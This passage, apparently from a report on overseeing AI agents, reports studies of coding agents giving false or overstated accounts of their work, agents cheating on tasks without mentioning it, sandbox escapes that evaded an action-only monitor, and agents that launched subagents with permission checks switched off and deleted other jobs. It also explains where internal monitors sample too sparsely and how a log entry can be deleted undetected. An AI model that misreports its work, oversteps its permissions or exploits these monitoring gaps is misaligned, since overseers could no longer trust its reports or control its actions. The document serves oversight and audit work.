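An agent can also read a defect and misreport it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and reported that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one in the file that lacked it. A check of which files the agent opened would not detect the false report.

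### Unfaithful claims in ordinary coding work

OverclaimBench uses artificial tasks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked at real ones from SWE-chat. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 such claims with the logs and sorted them into four categories:

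| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to a branch that the pull request did not use |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
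| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy," but the health check concerned the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. The taxonomy divides the four categories into eleven subtypes. The largest, at 32.4% of claims, covers agents that said their work was complete when a required part was missing.

Much of the work behind these reports was real. Before writing "Done," the agent had merged the changes and 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the result to the wrong place. So tests and health checks can all succeed while the report is wrong.

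Only 3.8% of the claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, agents often claimed to have read files that they had not opened. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues started from claims that users had challenged, so the shares in the table probably reflect what users catch as much as what agents get wrong. A user can easily notice that a bug is still there, but sees no sign that the agent never opened a file.

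To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 435 reports, regardless of whether anyone had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond them, not merely because nobody had tested it. They left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing, so the true share could be higher. They caution that the figure describes their sample and not the whole collection, which comes from developers who volunteered to share their logs.

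Correcting a report took an average of 4.29 further turns from the user (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.57). In these cases, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions.

The minutes leave out the time users spent reading and thinking, so they understate the burden on users. But much of the follow-up went into finishing the job. In the "Done" case, the agent would have had to find the right destination and send the changes there anyway. The false report did harm mostly by causing a delay and leaving the user to discover the problem.

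### Automated checks compared

Few people will compare every report with a log by hand, so all three studies used language models for part of the checking, with widely varying results.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to judge whether any action in the log supported a given claim. They then coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's answers. The model judged 66 of these claims to be supported, while they judged 36 to be. They agreed with the model on only 55 claims. The model accepted 37 claims that they rejected, and rejected seven that they accepted. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. They kept the omission figures, which use some of the same model's matches, because accepting too many matches could only make omission look lower than it was.

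Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, a checker that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the record of the work that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record using questions based on the taxonomy, and returns a verdict with the evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

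| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful ones. A checker can't score well on it just by accepting every claim. This matters here because, judging by the published scores, only about a fifth of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful.

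In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll," but the page it built had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch and the baseline did not. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. In one, an agent reported that installing a package had created a certain file, as it normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed the file was there.

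The counts from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich imply a macro-F1 of about 56% for their judge. The comparison with FaithDetector is not a fair one, though, for several reasons:

- GPT-6 Astra is a newer and much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5.
- FaithDetector could search the full record, whereas the Haiku judge received a set of candidate actions. A command that starts the tests does not show whether they passed, but its output does.
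- The Haiku judge saw only the claims that simple matching had failed to place. Yang and colleagues tested a broader range of claims and left out those that they could not settle themselves.
- The human labels came from different people applying different rules.

The taxonomy is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the baseline scored 80% without it. Even in Yang and colleagues' own test, the taxonomy's effect is unclear, because FaithDetector also checked the report claim by claim and had to give evidence, while the baseline answered one open question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the taxonomy and that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

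Smyth and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by having a program establish which files the agent touched. Their model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only had to interpret the wording of the report. When they repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't establish its accuracy, and they give no comparison with human judges. Their method also requires a claim that a program can test, such as "I read all 240 files", which usually rules out claims like "the bug is fixed".

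FaithDetector seems accurate enough for everyday use in directing a reviewer's attention, but not in replacing the reviewer, since it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Using it to train agents would be riskier. Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade an imperfect detector, and that a reward for avoiding false claims would favor reports with very little content. They suggest testing any such scoring on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious.

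### False completion claims in system cards

Developers also measure this behavior and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims," and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

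Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures could be right, because a model might describe its own code changes honestly and still exaggerate how many files it had read.

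Newer versions are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from misreporting its own work, but it matters to any company that deploys the model with custom instructions. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose card has separate sections on honesty and on impossible tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OverclaimBench did not include the 5.1 or 5.2 models.

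OpenAI has tried to train its models not to give misleading reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, so the training did not solve the problem. It may have helped somewhat, but nobody ran the same test on a version without it to find out.

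### Linking each claim to the log

Another approach is to attach evidence to each claim so that reports are easier to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention several such systems. LEDGER builds a graph that connects an agent's claims to the evidence in its session. HANSEL extracts evidence from a web agent's run for a person to inspect. TRACER records which tool result supports each claim as the model writes it.

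*OceanMind* (2026) describes a system that analyzes ocean data and reports the results. After the analysis has run, the system collects a record of the steps and small packets of computed results, such as trends and event counts. A language model writes the answer from these, and software checks that the answer has the required structure. Some assessments also separate computed evidence from indirect support and gaps in the data. The design limits the material the model works from, but the model can still misread a trend, and the structure check would not catch that error.

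A link works best for a claim about an action, because it can point to the tool call for that action. For a claim about a result, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that the link should lead to the action that verified the result. If there is none, the interface could mark the claim as unverified, for example when an agent reports "All tests pass" but no tests had run.

The evidence also has to fit the claim. The agent that reported a new version "deployed and healthy" could have linked to a real health check, but that check was of the old version. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that agents state which version a claim concerns, the conditions of the check and anything that remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. They suggest that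 the agent should have reported that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that startup in the real program still needed checking.

Links cannot reveal an action that the report leaves out, because there is no claim to link. To find omissions, software would have to start from the log and list every payment, deletion or outgoing message that the report does not mention. That list would be short enough to read, and it would have included the change to Norwood's account number.

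The report on invoice 1047 contains two claims. "I paid invoice 1047" could link to the payment entry, which shows $82,000, and "as approved" could link to the manager's click at 14:02. Both links would work, but neither would show that the manager's screen displayed $1.00.

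## What automated monitors and human reviewers are given to read

Software usually shortens an agent's run several times before a person judges it. Suppose the agent that paid invoice 1047 made 300 tool calls in an hour, and one of the first changed Norwood's bank account number in the supplier file. By the time a compliance officer looks at the run, little of it may be left:

| Stage | What remains | What has gone |
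|---|---|---|
| Full run | The model's reasoning, 300 tool calls and their results | Only what the harness did not record |
| Reasoning summary | The calls and results, with a paragraph in place of pages of reasoning | Most of the model's doubts and rejected options |
| Sampled transcript | The 20 calls around the payment | The change to the account number |
| Monitor's score | "Suspicion: 7 out of 10" | The evidence behind the score |
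| Flagged excerpt | The $82,000 payment call and a sentence on why it stood out | Everything else |

The officer compares the $82,000 with the invoice, finds that they match and closes the case. That decision is sensible given the excerpt, but the suspicious step happened elsewhere in the run.

### Reasoning summaries and signed reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

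Customers mostly cannot read a model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation on extended thinking, the company's name for this reasoning, customers' software receives a summary written by a separate model, along with the full reasoning, encrypted in a field called "signature". When an agent uses tools, the customer's program must return both unchanged so that the model can continue its reasoning. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which developers can request a summary but not the raw reasoning. A business that does not let OpenAI store its conversations can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request.

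Anthropic uses the signature to verify that a Claude model generated the block. Only Anthropic can run this check because customers have no public key for it. A valid signature is not evidence that the summary matches the reasoning. An auditor who keeps the block for invoice 1047 can read the summary but cannot compare it with the original reasoning, which only Anthropic can open.

Some of the loss is deliberate, because summaries help prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's outputs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a 186-page document, describes a further step for Claude Fable 5, in which a smaller model paraphrases passages of 50 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on real transcripts. The defenses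 clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed.

Anthropic's training experiment measures what a competitor loses from summarization. It doesn't show how many bad runs a monitor would catch, because a monitor needs different information. A summary might leave out a clever technique but keep the sentence in which the agent decides to ignore a restriction. A direct test would run the same monitor on full and summarized versions of the same runs and compare how many bad runs it catches.

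A summarizing model can also fail to produce a summary. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lost control of several agents during cybersecurity tests. One of them, running on Claude Mythos, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model summarizing the agent's reasoning apparently refused to continue. It instead wrote "I can't help with this line of thinking" and listed what it objected to, including deceiving the project's maintainers. The refusal was a useful warning, but readers couldn't see the agent's reasoning when they most needed it.

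Even the full text can omit what a monitor is looking for. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing anything down. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Most business tasks are easier than the problems GPT-6 Astra solved, so a model may have worked through a task even if it wrote no explanation.

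### What monitors read and how often

Designers also have to decide how much of the agent's text a monitor should see. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it. In the invoice case, such a classifier would see a request to pay $82,000 but could not check it against the invoice, which arrived as a tool result.

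Anthropic published error rates for this classifier when it introduced auto mode in March 2026. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases.

For its own staff's agents, Anthropic also uses offline monitors, which read activity after it has happened. ai.rud.is lists the coverage described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026):

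| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

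The prompt is everything the model received before it produced the output, including its instructions and earlier tool results. A monitor that read only the output for invoice 1047 would see the agent's reasoning and payment request but not the invoice, so it could catch an agent that wrote about stealing money but probably not one that misread a number on it.

Sampling 25% of calls can cover more than 25% of a run. If each call has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of receiving at least one of ten calls. The prompt for a late call also repeats much of what came before it, which probably explains why roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach the prompt-and-output monitor at some point. But a harmful call at the end of a run has only a 25% chance of reaching the monitor, because no later prompt will include it.

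At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance of seeing at least one of ten calls is about 2%, and with 100 calls it is 18%. According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk (the danger from models acting against their developers' intentions) all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an update from later in August, reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

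Some activity never entered the sample. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

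A missing alert can also mean that nobody recorded alerts. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology did not block anything on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and talked to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that disabled blocking also switched off the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic could later run a different classifier over the transcripts only because it had kept them. Apart from deliberate tests, that classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

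### How few runs reach a person

About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An online monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 blocks among the month's more than one billion decisions. The offline system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

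OpenAI's system also raised few alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real run triggered a highest-severity alert. The system reviews each run within 30 minutes after it ends, so it can prompt an investigation but cannot stop the action.

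These counts measure how much work the monitors create for people, not how many bad runs got through. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every run that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

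### What outside reviewers could establish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has examined this monitoring with several levels of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it raw model reasoning and unpublished information about their internal monitoring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. During those months, a METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

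The October review of Anthropic's risk report was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

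They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a reason to withhold some details, because a description of how to switch off a monitor could end up in a future model's training data. But outsiders then have to trust the people who have seen those details.

Reviewers had deeper access at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise carried out from July 21 to August 11 by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The pair could read the company's code and the monitors' prompts and settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated how much agent activity the system monitored and examined whether agents could disable it. They found a number of new vulnerabilities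 and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

OpenAI says it has fixed all the monitoring gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the findings do not show what the monitoring covers now.

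Someone reading the code can find a gap in coverage but can't count the bad runs that passed through it, because nobody has a full list of them. AISI avoids this problem by setting the tasks itself. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

One of these tests used a monitor that read only actions. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

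AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor was not one that a company uses on real work. In another AISI test, a pre-release version of the same model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so it may behave differently elsewhere. The result is best read as a warning about monitors that see only actions. It does not give a miss rate for Anthropic's or OpenAI's own systems.

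Rein (2026) concludes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that monitors and reviewers should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted input, and that companies should protect the software that records and displays transcripts as carefully as other critical security systems. Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in agents' reasoning and logs, so current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding what they did.

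### Why 42 of 100 bad runs are caught

Suppose a company monitors every run and has people check whatever the monitor flags. The monitor flags 70% of bad runs, and reviewers recognize 60% of the bad runs they receive. Out of 100 bad runs:

- The monitor passes 30, and no person sees them.
- Reviewers receive 70 and dismiss 28 as harmless.
- Reviewers recognize the other 42.

The company catches 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, although it logs all 100 runs as monitored. The 28 runs that reviewers dismissed look even better in the log than the 30 that the monitor missed, because each has an entry recording that a person found no problem.

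The reviewers' 60% rate must be measured on runs that the monitor flagged. If the company measured its reviewers on a general mix of bad runs, it could not multiply the two rates, because a monitor probably flags the more obvious cases. With these figures, raising the reviewers' rate to 90% would help more than raising the monitor's to 90%, catching 63 bad runs instead of 54.

False alarms can make the result much worse. Suppose the 100 bad runs are among 100,000, and the monitor also flags 1% of the good ones. Reviewers then face 999 false alarms and 70 real cases. If they have time to review only 50 alerts, chosen at random, they will see about three bad runs and recognize two. A second filter that ranks the alerts well could recover most of this loss, but a poor one would discard real cases before anyone saw them. It would therefore be very useful to publish the share of test transcripts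 that make it through the whole pipeline.

### How carefully people review

Reviewers given the complete text still miss errors. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a study in which 20 practicing doctors answered 18 patient messages in a simulated records system. AI-written drafts accompanied the messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four drafts.

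Some doctors must therefore have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those drafts as carefully reviewed. The study was small and simulated, with no patients at risk, so its rates may not carry over to a clinic, and they don't transfer directly to payments or code. But the doctors were qualified and were checking short texts in their own field, which is easier than checking a 300-call run.

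In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Such a high rate does not prove that users click without reading, although people often cite it that way, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Someone who refuses 7% of requests at random approves 93% and stops only 7% of the bad ones. To tell whether users reviewed the prompts carefully, one must also know which requests they should have refused.

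Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the share of sessions run with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose between the same groups, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may be moving from checking each step to watching for problems, which could be a good use of attention if they notice them in time.

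After a run, people can check the agent's trace, a step-by-step list of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reports three user studies of such checking, with an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, which lists and summarizes the steps, participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long traces. The researchers then explored alternative designs and, on question-answering tasks, tested a new interface that let people start from a higher-level description and move down to the individual steps. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy barely improved.

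The extra confidence is a concern because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look again. The studies may also have made checking easier than it is at work. Participants had a browser, and many did the task themselves to see whether they got the same answer, which a finance manager cannot do with a payment.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite other research that points to the same habits. In interviews, 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, and in a study of four software engineers, attention declined as the task went on. They also cite a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct them. A company may therefore gain more by reducing the number of bad actions that reach reviewers than by relying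 on reviewers to catch them.

### Testing the reviewers

A company can plant errors to measure how well its own reviewers catch them, as Biro and colleagues did. For payments, it might add a few requests with a wrong amount or an unfamiliar bank account to the manager's ordinary queue, and make sure that approving one does not move money. If the planted requests are more obvious than real errors, or much more common, the manager will learn to spot them.

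Small tests give very uncertain results. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Catching 120 of 200 narrows the range to about 53% to 67%. A company that plants four errors a week would take almost a year to plant 200.

Planting errors in the reviewers' queue measures only the reviewers. If the company instead feeds in artificial bad runs at the start, before sampling and the monitor, it can count how many a person recognizes. In the worked example, that test would give the 42% directly, so the company would not have to estimate the two rates separately.

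Time per decision is easier to collect, since most approval systems already store when a request appeared and when the person answered. A 60-word approval card takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. If the manager approves forty in two minutes, or three seconds each, they did not read them all. A long time is much weaker evidence that the manager did read a card, because they may have been on the telephone.

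Reviewers' accuracy should also be measured alongside their speed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface saved time without making people noticeably more accurate. A company that recorded only the time could have counted this as either an improvement or a decline in care. The evaluation of *HANSEL* (2026), the evidence tool for web agents, examined speed and accuracy separately. Its 14 participants each used both HANSEL and an ordinary chat interface with links to sources, so the comparison did not depend on one group being quicker than the other. A sample this small can still miss a modest difference in accuracy.

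Planted errors and timing don't show whether a person could follow a whole run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. One way to check for this is to ask the reviewer of a completed run to reconstruct it. Using only the screens and summaries available at the time, the reviewer writes down what the agent did, what it changed outside its own workspace and which steps a person approved. Someone else then compares the answer with the log.

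The score should depend on the actions that matter, such as the change to Norwood's bank account number. Reviewers should be able to consult their original material, or the exercise will mostly test memory. The exercise takes far longer than a click, so a company could use it only on a small sample, preferably a random one that it does not announce in advance.

For invoice 1047, the finance manager would write that the agent paid Norwood Tools $1.00. The log shows $82,000, so the test would reveal that the screen was faulty, even though the manager had read it carefully and answered at a reasonable pace.

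## What hash chains and signatures show about a log

Comparing a reviewer's account of a run with the log works only if nobody has changed the log in the meantime. Hash chains and signatures can reveal such a change. How much they reveal depends on who holds the signing key and whether anyone outside the company has kept an earlier hash.

### A log with five entries

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers the previous hash as well as the entry itself. If e_i is entry number i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then:

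h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

The first entry has no predecessor, so h_0 is a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. The latest hash is called the head, and it depends on every entry so far. Suppose the agent's run for invoice 1047 left this log:

| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens invoice 1047 | h_1 = H(h_0, e_1) |
| 2 | Agent reads Norwood's supplier file | h_2 = H(h_1, e_2) |
| 3 | Agent changes Norwood's bank account number | h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) |
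| 4 | Manager approves the payment | h_4 = H(h_3, e_4) |
| 5 | Payment software sends $82,000 | h_5 = H(h_4, e_5) |

Someone who wants to hide the third event might edit entry 3 to read "Agent checks Norwood's bank account number". A checker who hashes the edited text together with h_2 gets a value that differs from the stored h_3, so the check fails at entry 3. If the editor also replaces h_3, the check fails at entry 4, because the harness computed h_4 from the old h_3.

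A more careful person deletes entry 3 and recomputes every hash after it. The approval becomes entry 3, with the hash H(h_2, e_4), and the payment becomes entry 4. Every hash in the new four-entry log is correct. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no secret, because anyone can run SHA-256.

Signing the head prevents this only if the person cannot use the signing key. Even then, if the harness signed the head after every entry, an attacker could cut the log off after entry 2 and present the old signed h_2 as the latest head.

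The remedy is for someone else to keep a copy of the head and the number of entries at that point. What the copy protects depends on when that person received it:

| Tampering | Copy taken after entry 2 | Copy taken after entry 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 1, after entry 5 | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 3, after entry 5 | Missed | Detected |
| Edit entry 1, between entries 4 and 5 | Detected | Missed |
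| Delete entry 3, between entries 4 and 5 | Missed | Missed |

An outsider can use the head copied after entry 2 to detect later changes to entries 1 and 2, and the head copied after entry 5 to detect later changes to all five. Even with both copies, the outsider would miss a change to entries 3 to 5 made before the second copy was taken, so a company that wants to rule this out has to send heads more often.

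A copy of the log cannot reveal a payment that the harness never logged. Zhao argues that ruling out unrecorded actions requires other evidence, such as a record of every action from a source other than the agent and the team that runs it.

### Keys that change after every entry

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for a machine that keeps its own log and that an attacker might later take over. The method protects the entries written before the takeover, even if nobody had received a copy by then.

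The machine shares a secret starting key, A_1, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a kind of hash that only someone with the key can produce or check. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who arrives after entry 5 finds A_6 but cannot recover the earlier keys. If the attacker removes entry 3, the approval moves to position 3 and the payment to position 4. Hiding the removal would require new codes for both, which the attacker cannot compute without A_3 and A_4. The trusted computer has A_1 and can compute every later key, so it will detect wrong codes. It will also detect if the end of the log is missing, because a finished log needs a closing entry with its own code.

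*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the method's limits. An attacker who takes over the machine controls what it writes from then on. The method can detect deletion, but preventing it requires a write-once disk or a paper printout. If the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer, it can instead send each entry as it writes it. Most office agents already depend on a constant connection to a model, so this simpler option is probably better for them.

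The method also assumes that whoever checks the log can trust the people who run the trusted computer. If the company runs both machines, it can recompute every code from A_1. The method then still protects the company against an intruder, but it doesn't protect a customer if the company itself alters the log.

### Tree-based logs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the start, so auditors must be able to challenge it repeatedly. Answering each challenge with a hash chain takes a lot of data, because linking an old entry to the current head requires all the steps in between. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, they estimate that a chain might need 800 MB, while their tree needs about 3 KB.

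The logger hashes each entry separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For the five-entry log, using the layout in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, the tree is:

```
          Root
         /    \
     L1234     L5
     /   \
  L12     L34
  / \     / \
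L1   L2 L3   L4
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, it contains three hashes: L4, L12 and L5. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get L3.
2. Combine L3 with L4 to get L34.
3. Combine L12 with L34 to get L1234.
4. Combine L1234 with L5 and compare the result with the root.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. After entry 2, the root was L12. An auditor who kept that value needs only L34 and L5 to compute the root of the five-entry log, without seeing any of the entries. If the logger had deleted or edited entry 1 or 2, the result would not match the log's current root. An auditor who last checked after entry 3 would need four hashes, because the proof would also have to supply the pieces of the old root.

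The proofs stay short because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. A log of a million entries needs 20 levels, since 20 doublings give 1,048,576, and an inclusion proof needs at most one hash per level. With SHA-256, that is at most 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach also show how to check that search results from a log are complete. Suppose each point in the tree stores the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes cover those figures. An auditor who asks for all payments above $50,000 can confirm that the logger held none back, because every branch left out of the answer must show a maximum of $50,000 or less. The check relies on whoever submitted the entries giving the right amounts, and it can't detect a payment that is missing from the log.

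These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. If a logger knows that nobody will audit a head, it can alter the entries behind that head without being caught. It can also show one version of the log to the company's auditor and another to its customer. Each version passes its own checks, and the conflict appears only if the auditor and customer compare roots. Laurie and colleagues leave this "split view" problem outside their specification and advise treating each log as a trusted third party.

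### Trusted timestamps and witnesses

A timestamping authority provides a time from outside the company. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies an exchange in which the company sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the log, and the token must not identify the requester.

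A timestamping authority's token shows that the data existed by the time stated in the token. If the manager approved invoice 1047 at 16:00 and the harness wrote 14:02 in the log, the token would still read 16:00 or later. But a token cannot show that an event happened after a given time, because a company can submit old data later. To show that the payment request came after the approval, the harness could include the approval's token in the request, since that token did not exist before the approval record did.

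Two timestamp tokens issued close together may not show which came first. Unless the timestamp authority guarantees ordering, their times must differ by more than the sum of their margins of error. If each token is accurate to within one second, an approval and a payment stamped 1.5 seconds apart could have happened in either order.

A witness is an outside party that checks whether a log has only grown. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness stores the last head it signed, requests a consistency proof from the log, and signs the new head only if the proof succeeds. One honest witness is enough to show that a log is append-only.

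Detecting a split view takes several witnesses. Suppose there are five, and readers accept a head only if three have signed it. Two conflicting heads would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If readers required only two signatures, the log could get two conflicting heads accepted by showing each to a different pair of honest witnesses.

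The witnesses also have to be independent of one another. When transparency.dev described its network, the network had 15 devices with custodians around the world, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, was behind all of them. Witnesses do not read the entries, so they would sign the head of a log that contained a false payment amount.

### Agent nonrepudiation

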